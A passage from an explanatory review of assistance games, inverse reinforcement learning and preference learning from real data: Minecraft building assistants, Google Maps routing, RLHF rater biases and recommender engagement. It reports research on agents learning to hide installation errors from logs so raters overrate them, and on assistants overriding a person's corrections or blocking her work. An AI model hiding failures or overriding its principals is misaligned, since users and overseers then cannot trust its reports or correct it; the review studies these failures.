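An assistant can also sample one goal from the posterior and pursue it. *Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning* (2024) compares this with QMDP in the maze of doors, keys and gems. When the quickest way to one gem would make another likely gem unreachable, QMDP kept both within reach, while sampling sometimes didn't. But in a maze where the inferred goals were wrong, QMDP failed, while sampling sometimes helped by luck.

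### Building houses in Minecraft

Until recently, researchers had solved assistance games only in tiny settings, with around ten possible reward functions. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) built an assistance game with more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals. A person and an assistant build a house together in a version of Minecraft, and only the person can see the plan. The building area is a grid of 11 × 10 × 10 cells, each empty or holding one of several types of block. The reward for placing or breaking a block is +1 if it brings the structure closer to the plan and −1 if it takes the structure further from it.

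There are too many possible goals to list and update a probability for each. But the plans come from houses that people designed for an earlier study, and these houses have a lot in common. A neural network can learn their shared features from training houses and predict the rest of a new house from what the person has built so far. It outputs a probability for each type of block in each cell. These separate probabilities are enough to compute the expected reward of placing a block, because the reward is a sum over cells.

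Laidlaw and colleagues first tried PPO, a standard method that learns a policy by trial and error. An assistant trained this way could easily build a house when given the plan, but was almost useless when it had to infer the plan. They think the feedback was too noisy, because the shared reward also depends on what the person does, and because an action that is sensible given the evidence can still turn out to be wrong. Early in training, most blocks the assistant placed were wrong, so it learned to do almost nothing.

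AssistanceZero separates predicting from acting. It extends AlphaZero, the program that mastered chess and Go by combining a neural network with a search through possible moves. AlphaZero's search requires a known reward and a known outcome for each move, but here both depend on the person's hidden plan. AssistanceZero therefore also trains its network to predict the plan and the person's next action. During the search, it samples the person's actions from these predictions and averages the reward over the predicted plans.

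Each assistant worked with a simulated person on 1,000 houses, which came from a separate test set:

| Assistant | Share of the house built by the assistant | Blocks placed or broken by the person |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 200 |
| PPO with memory | 0.0% | 203 |
| PPO without memory | 2.2% | 200 |
| The same, rewarded only for its own actions | 3.5% | 200 |
| The same, with extra training to place correct blocks | 7.2% | 191 |
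| AssistanceZero | 27.0% | 158 |

The share of the house that was finished also rose, from 71% when the simulated person worked alone to 80% with AssistanceZero. Laidlaw and colleagues warn that an assistant rewarded only for its own actions could be dangerous, because it might stop the person from building so that it can place the blocks itself.

AssistanceZero did just as well when search was switched off after training and it used only the network's policy. So its advantage over PPO came from better training, not from more computation during the game. Without memory, the assistant made no net progress on the house, presumably because it couldn't use the person's earlier actions as evidence.

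### Choosing the simulated person

An assistant trained with a simulated person may fail with real people, so Laidlaw and colleagues compared eight human models. Two learned to build houses as efficiently as they could, and one of these was close to Boltzmann-rational. Three imitated recordings of five real players, and three combined this imitation with a search for actions that make progress. The table shows the best model from each group that used the recordings. A lower prediction error means the model gave a higher probability to real players' actions.

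| Human model | Prediction error | Share of the house built after 10 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Efficient builder trained by PPO (near Boltzmann) | 12.23 | 99% |
| Efficient builder trained by AlphaZero | 6.85 | 100% |
| Imitation | 1.89 | 41% |
| Imitation with search | 1.98 | 75% |
| Real players | – | 80% |

The efficient builders were much too fast and predicted people badly. Imitation predicted single actions best, but its small errors built up and it fell far behind real players. Imitation with search came close to people on both measures. It also produced the assistants that worked best with the other human models, while the efficient builders produced the worst assistants.

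Laidlaw and colleagues then compared AssistanceZero with an assistant trained the way chatbots are in their early stages, first to predict what people do and then to imitate an expert human helper. With the best human model, the imitating assistant built 3% of the house and saved the simulated person about 4 actions out of 245. AssistanceZero built 26% and saved about 66. They didn't test reinforcement learning from human feedback, the usual next stage of chatbot training, because people would find it hard to judge a single step left or right.

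Sixteen people each built the same house five times. After a practice round, they built it alone, with each of the two AI assistants, and with an expert human helper, in random order. They needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone. On a scale from 1 to 5, they rated its helpfulness at 3.1 on average, compared with 1.7 for the imitating assistant and 4.0 for the human. They liked how it learned from corrections. For example, when it had built a wall too high, a player could break one or two blocks and it would remove the other extra blocks.

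This is strong evidence that an assistant can act well without being able to list the possible goals, but it doesn't test asking questions. The assistant could only move, place blocks and break blocks, so it had to learn from what players built and corrected. The players were also copying a plan the researchers had given them, so there was an exact reward function to find.

Laidlaw and colleagues suggest training chatbots in a similar way. One language model would simulate a user with a hidden task, and another would judge whether the assistant completed it. Over a long conversation, this would reward the assistant for asking useful questions. But it would need a realistic simulated user, and language models tend to predict that people will act more rationally than they do.

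### Guarantees from 2026

The Minecraft results come with no guarantee for other games. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) gives the first efficient learning methods with a guarantee. In each round of the paper's game, the person has a preference, which may be new, and takes an action. The assistant sees the action but not the preference, and responds. The two start with no common language, so they have to learn what each action signals.

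They compare the total reward with what the best fixed pair of policies would have earned in hindsight. Even a small game with ten possible preferences, and five actions each for the person and the assistant, has 5¹⁵ pairs, or about 30 billion. Their methods are guaranteed to earn about 63% (1 − 1/e) of the best pair's total, minus a shortfall whose average per round shrinks toward zero. Halving that average takes about 16 times as many rounds, or 4 times as many if the person and the assistant agree on a code beforehand. They also prove that no efficient method can guarantee a larger fraction in every game, unless two classes of problems that most computer scientists think are different turn out to be the same.

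The guarantee is for the worst case, so an assistant may do much better in a particular game. But the guarantee assumes that the person also follows a learning algorithm and that the assistant sees the reward after every round. An assistant that has to infer preferences from behaviour alone doesn't see the reward.

Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, looked for games in which one action by the person can reveal what she wants. In their example, a person and a robot have stacked two blocks and will each add one more. Shape A needs two blocks at the side, and shape B needs one at the side and one on top. Suppose the person wants A, but the robot gives it a probability of 20%.

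She puts a block at the side. A robot that uses ordinary IRL assumes that someone who wanted A would always do this and someone who wanted B would do it half the time, so its probability for A rises to only 33%. The robot therefore puts its block on top and completes B. If she puts her block on top instead, the robot puts its own at the side and still completes B. She cannot get the shape she wants whenever the robot's initial probability for A is below one-third.

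Lazarski and Fernández Fisac's robot assumes that the person chooses her action to inform it. If she wanted B, she could signal this without any disadvantage by putting her block on top, so the robot infers from a block at the side that she wants A. They proved that this reasoning gives the best possible result whenever each goal has its own signals and using them puts the person at no disadvantage. The computation is also fast, with a running time proportional to the number of goals times the number of actions for each player.

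The proof assumes a perfectly rational person who is trying to inform the robot. Suppose instead that she ignores the robot and, if she wants B, puts her block at the side half the time. If 80% of people want B, this robot builds the wrong shape 40% of the time, while the ordinary one does so 20% of the time. This agrees with Milli and Dragan's finding that reading people literally is the safer error. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac reply that their robot at least leaves the person in control, even if its model of her is inaccurate. In the example, anyone who learns how the robot interprets her actions can get either shape, which isn't true of the ordinary robot.

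### Overriding someone by mistake

A wrong human model can also lead an assistant to ignore a correction. Suppose the assistant is 98% sure that someone prefers route A, when it should be 73% sure, and she tells it to take route B. If the assistant believes that her instructions match her preferences 90% of the time, the instruction divides the odds on A by 9, from about 55 to 1 to about 6 to 1, so the assistant still chooses A. If it had started at 73%, the same instruction would have lowered the probability of A to 23%, and the assistant would have obeyed.

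Always obeying isn't ideal either. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a self-driving car, which should let its owner take over if it is going too fast in snow, but shouldn't let a child switch to manual driving by accident. The paper proves that in a series of separate decisions, a robot with a correct model never does worse on average than one that always obeys, and does better unless the person's orders are always the best ones. The robot gains this advantage only when it disobeys, so the advantage depends on the model being right.

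A model that leaves out something the person cares about makes a robot less obedient than it should be. Suppose a driver can take a road of 10, 20 or 30 kilometres, and the robot's model includes only length. She orders the 20-kilometre road because it is the only one without a toll. The robot calculates that the 10-kilometre road is best if she likes short roads, and the 30-kilometre road if she likes long ones. No reward function in its model makes the 20-kilometre road the best choice, except in a tie when length doesn't matter, so the robot will disobey however often she repeats the order.

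Irrelevant extra features have the opposite effect, because they give the robot more ways to make sense of an order. Milli and colleagues therefore recommend a model that is too complex over one that is too simple. They also found that a robot that ignores the prior and acts on the reward function that best fits the orders should obey a first order whenever any reward function in its model could justify it. If the robot is about to disobey a first order, its model is probably missing something, and it should obey. This robot also takes the same actions even if it is wrong about how rational the person is. But ignoring the prior can be dangerous, as it was for the simulated car that collided in 17% of the most dangerous encounters.

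Another response is to treat the person's biases as uncertain too. In *Zero-Shot Assistance in Sequential Decision Problems* (2022), the hidden state contains her reward and bias parameters, and the assistant gives advice instead of acting for her. This makes the assistant less likely to be confidently wrong, provided her real biases are among those it considers. The assistant still needs a prior over her biases and preferences, so Armstrong and Mindermann's problem remains.

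### If there is no reward function to find

In an assistance game, the assistant can be uncertain about which reward function a person has, but it assumes that she has one. In *The Specification Trap*, Spizzirri (2026) argues that this assumption is a basic flaw, drawing on the philosopher Isaiah Berlin, who held that values such as liberty and equality often have no common measure. If Berlin is right, there is no correct rate at which to trade one such value for another, so the reward function that the assistant is trying to learn doesn't exist.

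The smoker with three motives chooses a cigarette over gum, gum over nothing, and nothing over a cigarette. If an assistant sees each of these choices equally often and has no prior reason to favour any option, the reward function that fits best gives all three options the same value. The assistant concludes that she doesn't care which she gets. Asking about her preferences then seems useless, so it won't ask, even though she has a definite answer to each of the three comparisons.

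One approach is to keep several objectives separate and rule out only options that are worse on every objective. Spizzirri accepts that this represents people's values better, but points out that the assistant must still pick one of the remaining options. It can do this by weighting the objectives, choosing arbitrarily, or asking the person every time. He thinks the first two give up on the problem and the third is impractical at scale. Asking may still be practical for rare, important decisions, where the inconvenience of a question is small compared with the harm of a mistake.

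Another reply is to keep updating the reward function as the person responds. Spizzirri calls this a step in the right direction, but argues that each update only gives the system a new fixed target, and that more recent behaviour is no better than earlier behaviour as a guide to what the system ought to do. He would prefer systems whose values develop through continuing interaction with people, though he says it is an open question whether anyone can build them.

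Spizzirri's argument depends on Berlin's view, which other philosophers dispute, and a single reward function may be a good enough approximation even if the view is correct. He says that a fixed specification is often adequate for a limited tool that people monitor. A Minecraft assistant fits that description, but an assistant that helps someone decide whether to move abroad for work or stay near her parents may not.

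## From small experiments to real human data

The Minecraft players had an exact plan to copy, which people in real life rarely have. Small experiments supply several other things that records of real life usually lack:

| In a typical small experiment | In records of real life | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The observer knows the states and what each action leads to | The record leaves out much of what the person saw and expected | A mistaken belief looks like a preference |
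| Every action has a label | Someone has to pick the actions out of video or text | A reflex or an accident counts as a choice |
| The observer knows all the options | The person may have noticed only some of them | The inferred preference can be the reverse of the true one |
| One person has the same preferences throughout | Many people appear briefly, and their tastes change | The inferred reward is an average that suits nobody |
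| The task ends after a few dozen steps | Plans last for months or years | Unpleasant work that someone does for a later benefit looks enjoyable |
| The researchers chose the true reward | Nobody knows the true reward | A wrong answer goes unnoticed |

### Deciding what counts as an action

IRL needs a record of states and actions. A car can log its position and the driver's steering, but a video is only a series of images, often with gaps. A program has to infer from the images what people did, which already involves a judgment about what they wanted.

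Suppose a video shows a cook jerking her hand away from a hot pan and knocking a cup off the table. If an action classifier labels this "breaks a cup", a program that learns preferences from the labels will infer that she wanted the cup broken, whereas if the label is "reflex", it will infer nothing about the cup. Choosing between the labels requires a theory of which movements express preferences, and a learner that uses a ready-made classifier inherits its designers' theory. The learner can't correct that theory from the video, because the video doesn't show what the cook was thinking.

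Websites mostly avoid this problem, since they can store exactly what was on the screen and every click. But clicks reveal little about people who rarely use a computer, or about preferences for things like swimming or living near the sea.

### Many people, seen briefly

Most large data sets contain short records of many people. Economists distinguish panel data, which follow the same people over time, from repeated cross-sections, which sample different people each time. Suppose a city finds that 40% of commuters cycled in May and 42% in June. Perhaps 2% of commuters switched from the bus to cycling and everyone else carried on as before. Or perhaps 20% started cycling and 18% stopped, so more than a third changed their habits in a month. We can't tell from the two surveys which happened, although only the first case suggests settled preferences.

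Brief records also make it hard to distinguish people with different goals from people at different stages of the same plan. If one student spends an evening revising and another spends it at a party, they may have different goals, or the second may have sat her exam that morning.

Some companies have long records of individuals, but these have systematic gaps. A student's browsing history shows months of reading course notes but is less likely to show the exam she passed or the job she got as a result, so the observer sees the effort without the benefit.

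### Ninety-nine days of boring work

Even a complete record of behaviour can mislead an observer who judges models by how well they predict. Suppose a student does dull exercises for 99 days and sits an exam on the hundredth. A model in which she enjoys the exercises correctly predicts her behaviour on 99 of the 100 days. A model in which she wants to pass the exam could be correct on every day, but only if it also describes accurately how she works.

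Say the first model gives exercises a probability of 99% every day. The second gives the exam a probability of 99% on the last day, but expects her to take one day off in ten before that, so it gives exercises only 90%. The record is then far more probable under the first model:

(0.99⁹⁹ × 0.01) / (0.9⁹⁹ × 0.99) ≈ 127

The second model is right about what she wants and slightly wrong about how hard she works. That small error counts 99 times, while the first model's large error counts once. If the university then lets her take the exam on day 20, the first model predicts that she will keep doing the exercises, and an assistant relying on it might send her more. The opposite mistake happens with a procrastinator, who cares about the work but looks indifferent.

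More detailed data might favour the right model, because a student who wants to pass would skip topics that aren't on the exam. But a more realistic model doesn't always predict better. For years, language models that treated a sentence as a string of words predicted text better than models that used its grammatical structure. Another option is to give extra weight to the predictions that depend most on what the person wants, such as predictions of what she does on exam day. Picking those predictions takes some prior idea of what she might want.

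### Routes on Google Maps

According to Rawat and Rust, the largest published application of IRL to real behaviour is in Google Maps. *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* (Barnes et al., 2024) treats each road segment as a state and each turn as an action, which gives an MDP with 200 million states, and learns from 110 million trips. The reward for a segment depends on its predicted travel time, length, surface, speed limit and road type. The largest model also has a separate parameter for every segment, for a total of 360 million parameters.

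Solving a planning problem of this size every time the reward changes would take too long, so Barnes and colleagues assumed that a driver weighs all possible routes, with some randomness, for the next few segments and then takes the single best route. Looking ahead ten segments gave the most accurate routes, and training was 70% faster than with maximum entropy IRL. They suggest that people may plan in this mixed way, but the evidence is weak because the accuracy of the two methods differed by only about 0.2 percentage points.

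They reported a 16% to 24% improvement in route quality, measured by how often the suggested route exactly matched the one the person took. The baseline was the fastest route, adjusted by hand-tuned penalties for things like U-turns and unpaved roads. For driving worldwide, the share of exact matches rose from 42.8% to 49.6%, a relative increase of about 16%. For mopeds and scooters, in a smaller set of test regions, it rose from 44.8% to 55.6%, or about 24%. The average overlap between the suggested and actual driving routes rose only from 69% to 72%, so many of the old mistakes must have been small.

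The task was unusually well suited to IRL. The trips came from people using the app for navigation, so the observer knew each destination and didn't have to infer it. The road network was also known, and a turn leads to the same road every time. Trips are short, and many people drive on the same roads, so no single driver has to supply much data. Barnes and colleagues also removed trips with loops, poor location data or unusual length.

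Learning a reward function also had a practical advantage over learning a policy. The researchers could compute the reward of every segment once, store it, and then use a fast route search for any destination, whereas a policy would have needed a separate calculation at every step of every new route.

The test trips took place on the same roads as the training trips but on different dates, so the results are good evidence that the model can predict routes but weaker evidence about preferences. In the nine cities where Barnes and colleagues compared methods, a weighted sum of road features raised exact matches for driving from 42.7% to 45.5%, and giving each segment its own parameter instead raised them to 49.3%. Those parameters can fit things other than preferences. In Nottingham, the map wrongly marked a road as private because of a gate that is never closed, and the model learned to cancel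 the error with a large bonus for the gated segment. The bonus improves the directions, but it reflects the fact that the gate stays open rather than a liking for gated roads, and it would send drivers to a dead end if someone started locking the gate.

Some of the drivers were presumably following the app's directions, so a match may show only that they trusted the app. The model also learns one reward function for each region, which can't represent a driver who hates motorways more than her neighbours do. Models trained in one region did worse in others. Barnes and colleagues attribute this to local preferences, although local quirks in the map could have a similar effect. They acknowledge that some of the learned rewards won't reflect what users want. That is a minor problem for an app that only has to suggest roads people are willing to take, but it would be more serious if a city used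 the same rewards to decide where to build roads.

### Comparisons that train language models

The most common real use of preference inference is probably in training language models. A rater sees two responses to the same prompt and picks the better one. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), developers fit a reward function to many such choices and then train the language model to produce responses with a high reward. They usually assume the Bradley–Terry model, named after two statisticians who published it in 1952:

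P(rater prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(reward of A − reward of B)))

This is Boltzmann choice with two options and α = 1.

The data avoid some of the problems in the table, because the options are on the screen and the action is a click. But the click may not reflect what the rater wants. In one experiment, people read about Linda, an outspoken philosophy graduate who cares about discrimination. Most judged it more probable that she is a bank teller active in the feminist movement than that she is a bank teller. The first can't be more probable than the second, since every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. A rater who makes this mistake will also reward a chatbot for making it.

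Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, proposed to give each comparison its own value of α. A language model estimates the probability D that the rater's choice reflects a cognitive bias, and then

α = 1 / (1 + exp(−k(θ − D)))

where θ is the level of suspicion at which a choice starts to lose influence and k is how sharply this happens. With θ = 0.5 and k = 10, a choice with D = 0.2 gets an α of 0.95, and one with D = 0.8 gets 0.05. The estimate concerns the choice and not just the question, so a rater who answers the Linda question correctly keeps her influence.

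They tested this on questions designed to trigger biases, with simulated raters who preferred the biased answer three times out of four. On the larger of two data sets, which covered 29 kinds of bias, a language model answered correctly 42.4% of the time before this training, 1.7% after training with a fixed α, and 67.6% after training with a varying α. Changing the fixed value made no real difference, because most of the choices were still biased.

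The method depends heavily on how well the judging model recognises biases. Accuracy rose by more than 80 percentage points for the 21 biases that the judge detected reliably, but by at most one point for the four where it did little better than chance. Horter and colleagues also used 20 labelled examples of each bias to correct cases where the judge systematically identified the wrong answer as biased. No human raters took part, and the questions had a preferred answer that the researchers could check, unlike a question about whether a chatbot should be blunt or tactful.

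Horter and colleagues accept that reinterpreting people's choices risks paternalism, but say they do it only where psychologists have long found people to be less rational. This defence is reasonable for the Linda question, where the mistake is logical. For most other questions, the judge's opinion about what counts as a bias is a normative assumption of the kind Armstrong and Mindermann described, and raters might reject it.

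### Differences that raters don't notice

Raters can also miss something because they don't have time to look for it. Xing (2026), in *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*, models each comparison like this:

log-odds of preferring A = default + attention × true difference in reward

The default covers habits such as picking the first response or the longer one. Suppose one of two medical answers contains a dangerous dosing error that makes it worse by 4. If raters are in a hurry and their attention is 0.05, the log-odds are 0.05 × 4 = 0.2, and they prefer the correct answer 55% of the time. If they gave full attention to two harmless answers that differ by 0.2, they would also prefer the better one 55% of the time. Fitting the Bradley–Terry model gives a difference of 0.2 in both cases.

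More ratings would at least show which medical answer is better, but getting this right 95% of the time would take more than 80 ratings. Halving the raters' attention would roughly quadruple that number. More ratings wouldn't correct the size of the difference, which would stay at 0.2.

When raters' attention varies between comparisons, the learned ranking can be wrong even if the majority is right in every pair. In an example based on Xing's, three responses A, B and C have true rewards of 2, 1 and 0. Raters prefer A to B 60% of the time, A to C 60% of the time, and B to C 88% of the time, because the flaw in C is easy to see next to B. If each pair comes up equally often, the best-fitting Bradley–Terry rewards are about 0.98 for A, 1.11 for B and 0 for C. B ranks first because it beats C so often, even though A beats both of the others. Collecting more votes would make these estimates more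 precise but would not correct the ranking.

A single reward can fit the votes exactly only if the log-odds add up to zero around every loop. Here, going from A to B to C and back to A gives 0.4 + 2 − 0.4 = 2. Xing looked for loops with nonzero sums in votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from different language models. After leaving out ties and rarely compared pairs, he had about 15,000 votes on 32 models. Such loops accounted for 4.2% of the variation in the log-odds. Random noise alone would produce 2.5% on average, and would produce 4.2% or more less than 1% of the time.

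No single reward fits these votes exactly, but the misfit is small. Attention isn't necessarily the cause, because the votes pool different people and questions, and Xing points out that pooling can create loops by itself. He also proved that ratings alone can't separate rewards, attention and defaults, because any set of rewards fits the votes if one assumes suitable defaults. Separating them requires other evidence, such as how long raters spend on each comparison.

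### Raters who see only part of what happened

Even a careful rater can't judge actions she doesn't see. Language models increasingly act as agents that run programs and search the web, and the person rating the result may see only a summary or a log. In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) worked out what RLHF learns in this situation. They assume that raters follow the Boltzmann model but judge what they believe happened rather than what actually happened.

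In one of their examples, an agent installing software can keep error messages out of the log. The user values a failed installation at −2 if she sees the error and at −3 if the agent hides it, because a hidden error is harder to fix. She values no attempt at 0. When the log contains no message, she can't tell whether the agent hid a failure or never tried. If she thinks there is a 10% chance of a hidden failure, she values the silent log at −0.3. She therefore prefers it to a log with an error message, and RLHF teaches the agent to hide errors. To prevent this, she would have to put the chance of a hidden failure above two-thirds.

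Lang and colleagues call this *deceptive inflation*, where the agent makes the user overestimate how well it did. The opposite failure is *overjustification*, where the agent gives up something of value to stop the user from underestimating it. For example, it may fill the log with details she doesn't want because she would otherwise suspect that it had done nothing. Lang and colleagues proved that, when the same events always produce the same log, a policy that looks best to raters but isn't actually best must involve at least one of these failures.

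One remedy is to model what the user believes when she sees each log. In four simulated cases where standard RLHF failed, this produced the best policy in three, though Lang and colleagues attribute one of those successes to luck. Even a correct model of her beliefs can leave the reward function ambiguous. A successful installation leaves the same log whether or not the agent suppressed error messages, so her ratings depend only on the average value of the two cases. A reward function that strongly favours suppressing errors can therefore fit all her ratings. Unlike the ambiguity from potential shaping, this one can change which policy is best.

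Without such ambiguity, small errors in the model of her beliefs cause only small errors in the inferred values. This result is more reassuring than the theorems about slightly wrong discount factors, but someone still has to find out what users believe when they read a log with thousands of lines.

### Clicks and considered preferences

Recommender systems, which choose what people see on social media and video sites, infer preferences from clicks, likes and viewing time. Their designers usually treat more engagement as a sign that users are getting more of what they want. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, compare this to a party host who refills a bowl of crisps after seeing a guest finish it, when the guest may be hoping the host will take the bowl away.

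In their model, a user looks at one item after another. Each item is worth v to her while she is still interested, and after each one she stays interested with probability q. Looking at an item takes time that would be worth W elsewhere. Once she has lost interest she would like to leave, but each item tempts her to look at one more with probability p. On average,

items viewed = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

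net benefit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

She stays away from the site if the net benefit would be negative. With v = 2, W = 1 and q = 0.8, this gives:

| Chance that an item tempts her to continue | Items viewed | Net benefit to her |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 4 |
| 0.8 | 9 | 1 |
| 0.83 (five-sixths) | 10 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0 | 0 |

As a site makes its items more tempting, a user's visits get longer until she suddenly quits. The level of temptation that maximises engagement leaves her with no benefit. But the site could also raise the number of items she views from 5 to 10 by making them more interesting. With q = 0.9 and no temptation, she views 10 items and gains 10. Visits of the same length can therefore benefit her a lot or not at all, and owners who observe only the length can't tell which, even if they care only about her welfare.

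Kleinberg and colleagues assume that the user's considered preferences are her real ones, as Evans and colleagues did with Alice and the doughnuts.

The gap also shows up in data from real users. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, studied 806 Twitter users in February 2023. For each user, they collected the first ten tweets that the site's engagement-based algorithm would have shown and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed. They then asked whether the user wanted to see tweets like each one. Users rated the algorithm's tweets only 0.06 standard deviations higher than the recent ones, and they rated its political tweets 0.18 standard deviations lower than the recent ones. Yet Twitter's own experiments had found that the algorithm made people spend more time on the site.

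*Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) describes a field experiment on a short-video platform that shows how a recommender system can misinterpret an attempt to help users. Between 1 and 5 a.m., the platform promoted videos in which celebrities told viewers to go to bed. Late-night use rose by 14.75% among the users who got these promotions, and total use rose by 2.18%. Use stayed higher for weeks after the campaign ended. Luo and colleagues' explanation is that the system had been showing some users too few celebrity videos, and that it recommended more after the campaign revealed that these users would watch them.

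Luo and colleagues describe this as correcting a bias in the system's beliefs about what users like. That is true if watching a video at 3 a.m. shows that someone wants more such videos. The campaign assumed instead that many of these people would be better off asleep. The experiment measured use, not sleep or satisfaction, so it can't show which view is right.

Engagement and welfare don't always conflict. *Towards welfare-oriented recommendations in activity-travel behavior* (2026) cites a large field experiment by Donnelly and colleagues, in which personalised rankings brought consumers substantial gains over a standard list of bestsellers, although some gained much more than others. But the experiment measured consumer surplus, which economists normally estimate from choices, so the result also relies on choices reflecting preferences. The Prosocial Ranking Challenge's *It's Possible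 to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement* reports that changes to social media feeds can make people less polarised while they engage just as much, a difference that usage data alone would not have revealed.

### Testing preferences without a true reward

The usual test of inferred preferences is to hold back some of a person's choices and see whether the preferences predict them, as Barnes and colleagues did with trips from different dates. This catches models that have fitted noise. But a mistake that someone makes regularly will appear in the held-back choices too. If a smoker buys cigarettes every day, a model in which she values smoking will pass the test, even if buying them is a mistake.

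Predicting behaviour in a new environment is harder. Rawat and Rust liken the economists' simulations of new taxes to crash tests. If Denmark actually cut its tax on new cars, researchers could compare car owners' behaviour with the model's predictions. The most useful environments are those where rival explanations predict different behaviour, such as an early exam for the student who does dull exercises. But a failed prediction doesn't show which part of the model is wrong, since economists might have misjudged what car owners want, what they expect petrol to cost or how far ahead they plan. A successful prediction can also mislead, as it did in the maze experiments.

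Researchers can also ask people what they want. *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026) describes a way to compare answers and behaviour in the same people. Participants had one minute to scroll through a mock feed of eight posts and react as they normally would. They then divided ten coins among the posts according to how much they wanted similar ones in their ideal feed. A mismatch between reactions and coins shows that at least one is a poor guide to what the person wants, but not which. The coins aren't real money, so someone might give several to a post about foreign policy because she would like to be the kind of person who reads about it.

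Ranking by stated preferences can also have side effects. When Milli and colleagues re-ranked each user's tweets by the user's own ratings, the feed became less angry and less partisan. This was almost entirely because it had fewer tweets from the other political side and less hostility towards the user's own side. Hostility towards the other side hardly changed. They had only about twenty tweets per user to choose from, so a site with millions of tweets might find civil ones from opponents that users would welcome.

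For language models, developers could give a few raters the complete record and plenty of time, then compare their judgments with the quick ratings. The comparison would show how often quick raters miss something, but only for tasks that a person can still check. Lang and colleagues mention the similar idea of mixing expensive ratings based on full information with cheap ones based on partial information.

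Asking people later whether they regret a choice has an advantage over asking in advance, because they know how it turned out. *Towards welfare-oriented recommendations in activity-travel behavior* treats regret as what a user lost by following a recommendation, whereas most researchers on recommender systems study what the platform lost by making a poor one. The user's loss is hard to measure because she didn't experience the alternative. She may regret a sensible choice that turned out badly by chance. Some regrets, such as a smoker's, may come decades too late to be useful. And if the recommendations changed her tastes, she may not regret following them even though she would have objected at the start.

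Random assignment can supply the missing alternative, at least for a group. Kleinberg and colleagues cite experiments that got people to stay off social media. Those who stayed off seemed no less happy than the others, and some seemed happier. This suggests at least some of their earlier use did them little good. The experiments don't show which people would be better off leaving, and some may have used social media to follow the news rather than to be happy.

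A person with a false belief can pass all of these tests. Someone who wrongly thinks a herbal remedy cured her back pain will buy it again, look for it in a new shop, tell an interviewer she wants it and never regret it. Only evidence about the remedy itself would reveal the mistake.
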